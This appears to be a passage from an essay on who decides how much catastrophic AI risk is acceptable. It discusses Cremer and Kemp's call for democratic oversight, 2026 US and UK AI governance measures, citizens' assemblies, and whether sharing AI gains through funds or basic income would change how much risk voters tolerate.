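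He finds a precedent in the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but a report on the question still called for further work. The project was secret, so the public had no say.

Doubts about consent given in hardship also apply to wealthy people, because if need can distort judgement, so can the prospect of a fortune. An investor is also freer than the care worker to turn the gamble down. It would be inconsistent to dismiss her acceptance as a product of her circumstances while taking his at face value. Each of them can accept the risk only for themselves.

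Delay also affects people who have no say in it, including the poor and sick people who, on Bostrom's argument, should prefer an earlier launch. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 percent of humanity. If a successful AI would save all of them from the day of its launch, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would be worthwhile, judged only by expected deaths, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If AI could save only a tenth of them, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough. This calculation adds up deaths regardless of who bears them, which is what Hansson objects to, and it leaves out future generations. Still, even a modest improvement in safety could justify a year's wait.

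Many philosophers think that endangering people is worse than failing to save them, which favours delay. This defence of delay is weaker for a government that slows AI while leaving people without housing or medicines it could already provide. Wiebe and Mullin point out that refusing a request for assisted dying leaves the person in the circumstances that led to it. The seventy islanders could relieve the thirty's poverty for $8,600 each. A man dying of a disease that only advanced AI might cure would still have reason to object to the delay, even if he were given money.

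## How AI risk policy gains or loses democratic consent

Nobody has held a vote on AI like the one the hundred islanders could hold on their machine. A fairly small number of researchers, executives and officials decide how much danger is acceptable, and few of them live in hardship.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) direct this complaint at the researchers. Both worked at university institutes that study threats to humanity. They argue that their field grew out of unusual values: that people should use technology to become more than human, that ethics should aim at the greatest total well-being, and that the far future matters most. On this "techno-utopian" outlook, failing to develop advanced technology is itself an existential catastrophe. A future where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new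 technology would count in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree, but their evidence is indirect. In one survey, only 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In another, 90 percent of respondents from a transhumanist association were men. Neither figure measures how many ordinary people share the outlook, and Cremer and Kemp call for surveys to find out.

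Values affect the advice that governments receive. Someone who hopes technology will overcome ageing may see a slowdown as a danger, while someone who expects nothing from AI may think it dangerous to speed up. Cremer and Kemp point out that *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, treats AI as the largest such risk of the next hundred years but recommends research on making it safe rather than delaying it or surveying citizens. A later version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) adds that the dominant approach matches the interests of elites who are helping to create the danger.

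Physicists had a similar dispute around 2000 over whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objected that the acceptable level of risk depended on the personal standards of whichever scientists the laboratory chose to consult. Those standards might not match the views of the public or of risk experts.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine policies on extreme risk, and a wider pool of citizens to approve them. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's finding that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a uniform group whose members are individually better. That finding concerns problems with a right answer. Diversity might therefore help a society estimate *p*, the chance of catastrophe, but it is less useful for *B* and *L*, because a sick person and a healthy one may want different things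 without either being mistaken.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that democracy is a safeguard, because voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that could kill many of them if they know they could be among the dead. This safeguard depends on voters caring whether they survive, so economic despair is the condition most likely to make it fail. As evidence, they cite the public's low support for using nuclear weapons, its strong support for action on climate change, and complaints from some experts that it is too cautious about genetically modified crops. This evidence is about whole populations, so it doesn't show what the most desperate voters would do.

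Critics replied beneath Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose donors fund much of the field. One commenter said that the paper covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and ignored how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic decision. A vote among the living does leave out everyone born later, but living and future people have much the same interest in preventing human extinction, since future people will exist only if the living survive.

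Other critics doubted that an unrepresentative field is a problem. They argued that people with different values can each concentrate on what they care about most, and that a few researchers do not control governments, which have to listen to many other interests. This is a reasonable defence of research, but it is weaker for proposals that would burden everybody, such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom considers to protect against people who would destroy civilisation.

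### What governments are doing

Fear of catastrophe can also make a government less democratic. Cremer and Kemp note that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack, and made its armed forces and intelligence agencies more secretive.

The American system for testing AI raises a milder version of the same worry. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models before the public. The terms are confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other groups, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked President Trump to publish the terms. They accepted that security might justify withholding some parts, but argued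 that the government has a duty to disclose the standards and how the process works, and that sharing them only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Officials were still refusing in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

"Voluntary" may also be the wrong word. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The government can therefore stop a release, but voters can't tell whether it stops the right ones without the standards.

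The companies' promises are public but weak. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies promised four layers of checks, some by outsiders and some at board level, and that the text leaves room for later legislation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. This makes the promises more specific, but each company still chooses its own auditor, and the public has no part in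 deciding how much risk is too much.

Americans elected the president who made these arrangements, which gives the arrangements some democratic authority. But a presidential vote covers hundreds of issues, and the next president can revoke policy made by executive order. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that Biden's 2023 order required companies to share safety test results with the government, and that Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Congress is at an impasse. States have passed AI laws, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots, but a White House proposal would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach to be further from public preferences than the European or Chinese one, even when the public is American.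 Americans in their study preferred government authority over AI to self-regulation by companies.

The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated the agreement should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

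There is a practical case for that order, because a British law alone would remove only a small fraction *e* of the worldwide danger, while an agreement among the large powers might remove much more. But a laid-off printer in Leeds can ask her MP to amend a bill, and she has no such influence over a text that twenty governments negotiate. The public is also less eager for international rules in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to such an agreement. In the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg, people in Britain preferred international rules to national ones, while Americans had no clear preference and people in China preferred national rules.

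The October 2025 statement on superintelligence goes further than any of these policies by making public approval a condition for lifting its proposed ban on development. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and scientific agreement on safety, but the statement defines neither. A 60 percent majority in an American poll and a referendum in every country would be very different tests, and the poll would leave out about 96 percent of the people at risk.

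Requiring both conditions does have the advantage that neither desperate voters nor confident scientists could authorise a dangerous system alone. On the island, a recession could turn minority support for the machine into a 51 to 49 majority. Under the statement's rule, the machine would still stay off as long as scientists thought it had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public would mostly be deciding about jobs, money and power.

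### Two complaints about AI policy

Aggrieved citizens could reject AI policy for opposite reasons. A courier who hopes AI will help him start a business might see safety rules as something pushed by people who can wait for AI's benefits because they already have good jobs and medical care. A call-centre worker might see rapid development as a scheme in which investors profit while she faces the danger and loses her job.

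The second complaint seems much more common, although the polls described earlier did not ask people to choose between the two. In Quinnipiac's polls, most people in the poorest households wanted more regulation, and only 9 percent of all adults opposed safety standards that might slow AI down. Most people who shared the courier's view should be in that 9 percent, along with others who simply think AI is safe. Duball quotes a version of the second complaint from Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who told NPR that the consequences of unsafe decisions by AI developers "are borne by the American people".

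The first complaint could still grow. People can want safety rules in general but dislike the law they get, particularly if it raises prices or seems to protect large companies from competition. The coalition behind the ARI letter supports oversight of AI but fears "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, and secrecy makes that fear hard to dispel.

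In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people outside the elite group cared more about safety than elites did, but had a weaker preference for putting government, rather than technology firms, in charge. If that pattern is real, many poorer people want protection from AI but don't have much faith in the officials who would provide it. A government that negotiated with companies in private could lose their support even though they were no more willing to accept a catastrophe than before, and officials would be seriously mistaken to read that loss as tolerance of risk.

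### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Ordinary polls record what people think before they have heard much about a subject. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lot, give them several days to hear evidence and discuss it, and ask them for recommendations. A deliberative poll surveys a larger sample before and after discussion to measure how opinions change.

Organisers have held public deliberations on AI, though on milder questions than extinction. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in small online groups to discuss how chatbots should behave. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI's effects. In early 2024, the Belgian government convened a panel of 60 citizens, chosen by lot, who met over three weekends to discuss AI policy. The Collective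 Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, worked with OpenAI to have about 1,000 Americans rank AI risks, and with Anthropic to have about 1,000 propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants in these two projects took part online without meeting to discuss their views, so the results don't show whether discussion would have changed their preferences.

Cremer and Kemp cite research in which deliberation often made people more concerned and more willing to act, and note that climate assemblies have recommended sweeping measures, including laws against ecocide. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, want assessments of catastrophic climate risk to inform such deliberation. The Meta forum moved opinion the other way, probably because its subject, how human a chatbot should sound, gives people little reason to become alarmed. Neither result is a sound basis for predicting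 what people would decide after a weekend of evidence about losing control of AI.

It is also unclear whether poor or distrustful people would come. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, sent invitations to 30,000 households and received fewer than 2,000 replies. Suppose 30 percent of the public distrust the government, and 2 percent of them accept an invitation, compared with 6 percent of everyone else. Only about one volunteer in eight would then be distrustful. Organisers can correct the proportions by reserving places, as Climate Assembly UK did for people with different levels of concern about climate change. But quotas cannot correct for how distrustful people differ from one another, and those who volunteer may be the least distrustful.

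Another difficulty is that people in lasting hardship would be outnumbered. If they make up one adult in ten, a panel of 60 would include about six of them, fewer than one for each discussion table of eight. A man who has been out of work for five years might find it hard to tell seven strangers with jobs that he does not much care what happens to the world. An assembly on AI risk could reserve more places for people like him and let some of them meet separately first. It would also have to pay for lost shifts and childcare.

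Even a well-designed assembly speaks only for its members until other people accept its work. People who distrust experts may see sixty strangers briefed by experts as another elite. This is a good reason to follow Cremer and Kemp's two-step proposal, in which an assembly examines a policy and the wider public then approves or rejects it. The second step would include voters who had heard none of the evidence, but they could at least read the arguments of people who had.

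### Sharing the gains

Governments might also win consent by giving people more to gain. A basic income would pay everyone a regular sum, and a public wealth fund would own shares in companies and pay dividends, as Alaska does with its oil money. A job guarantee would offer paid public work to anyone who wanted it.

Some evidence suggests that such schemes could raise support for AI. In YouGov's early May poll, people who expected everyone to gain from AI were more optimistic about it. But optimists may expect good things of every kind, so the poll does not show that a dividend would change anyone's mind. According to Jacobs, earlier research found that welfare payments did not stop workers displaced by technology from drifting towards populists. The Swiss villagers became less willing to accept nuclear waste when they were offered money, which suggests that an AI dividend could look like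 a bribe.

A guaranteed income and a job guarantee would probably suit different people. Jacobs asked workers what they would do if they no longer had a job but received a guaranteed income. Among those who worked mainly for pay, 79 percent said they would in effect retire. Among status-driven workers, 55 percent said they would look for another job, start a business or do similar work, and 57 percent of purpose-driven workers said they would volunteer or care for someone. A job guarantee might help the status-driven group more than cash, unless everyone regarded the guaranteed jobs as charity.

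Whether sharing the gains would make people less tolerant of catastrophic risk may depend on where the money comes from. In the extension of Jones's model, with log utility, the worker on a quarter of average consumption refuses the gamble if they get little of AI's growth but accepts it if they get a full share. A public fund that gave them a full share would therefore raise *B* enough for them to accept.

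Suppose the government instead doubled the worker's income today, whatever happened with AI. With no share in AI's growth, the worker would still refuse the gamble. With a full share, the highest risk they would accept falls from 42 to 37 percent, or from 17 to 11 percent if *γ* is 2. In the model, security that does not depend on AI makes people more careful because it gives them more to lose. The percentages are only as reliable as Jones's assumptions, but a government that wanted cautious voters would have reason to pay them before the gamble, from ordinary taxes.

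A fund that held AI shares would also give voters a financial reason to oppose safety rules, though a weak one at present. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and that OpenAI was seeking funding at about $1.4 trillion. A tenth of both companies at those prices would be worth $340 billion, or about $1,260 for each American adult, and a 4 percent annual payout would give each adult about $50. But if the companies grew a hundredfold, the payout would be about $5,000 a year, and a household living on $10,000 a year would find it hard to ignore a pause that threatened it. Investing the fund across the whole economy would weaken this incentive.

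A national fund would also give nothing to most of the people at risk. A garment worker in Bangladesh would face the same chance of extinction as an American shareholder but would have no dividend and no vote. If the same $340 billion were divided among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $40.

Direct evidence on tolerance for catastrophic technological risk is missing. The British and French surveys by de Courson and colleagues suggest that lifting people out of insecurity might reduce reckless gambling, but the lottery experiments with poor savers suggest the opposite. Neither the surveys nor the experiments involved a danger to life.

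Cash trials could test whether giving people more money changes their tolerance for catastrophic risk. From 2020 to 2023, the American non-profit OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people chosen at random from a group of 3,000 people on low incomes, and $50 a month to the other 2,000. A future trial of that size could ask both groups whether they would accept a 1 in 100 chance of extinction in exchange for a doubled income, and could detect a difference as small as 15 percent of one group accepting and 20 percent of the other. If researchers also told half of the recipients that their payments came from AI profits and would stop if AI slowed down, they could test whether a financial stake in AI makes people more willing to accept the risk.
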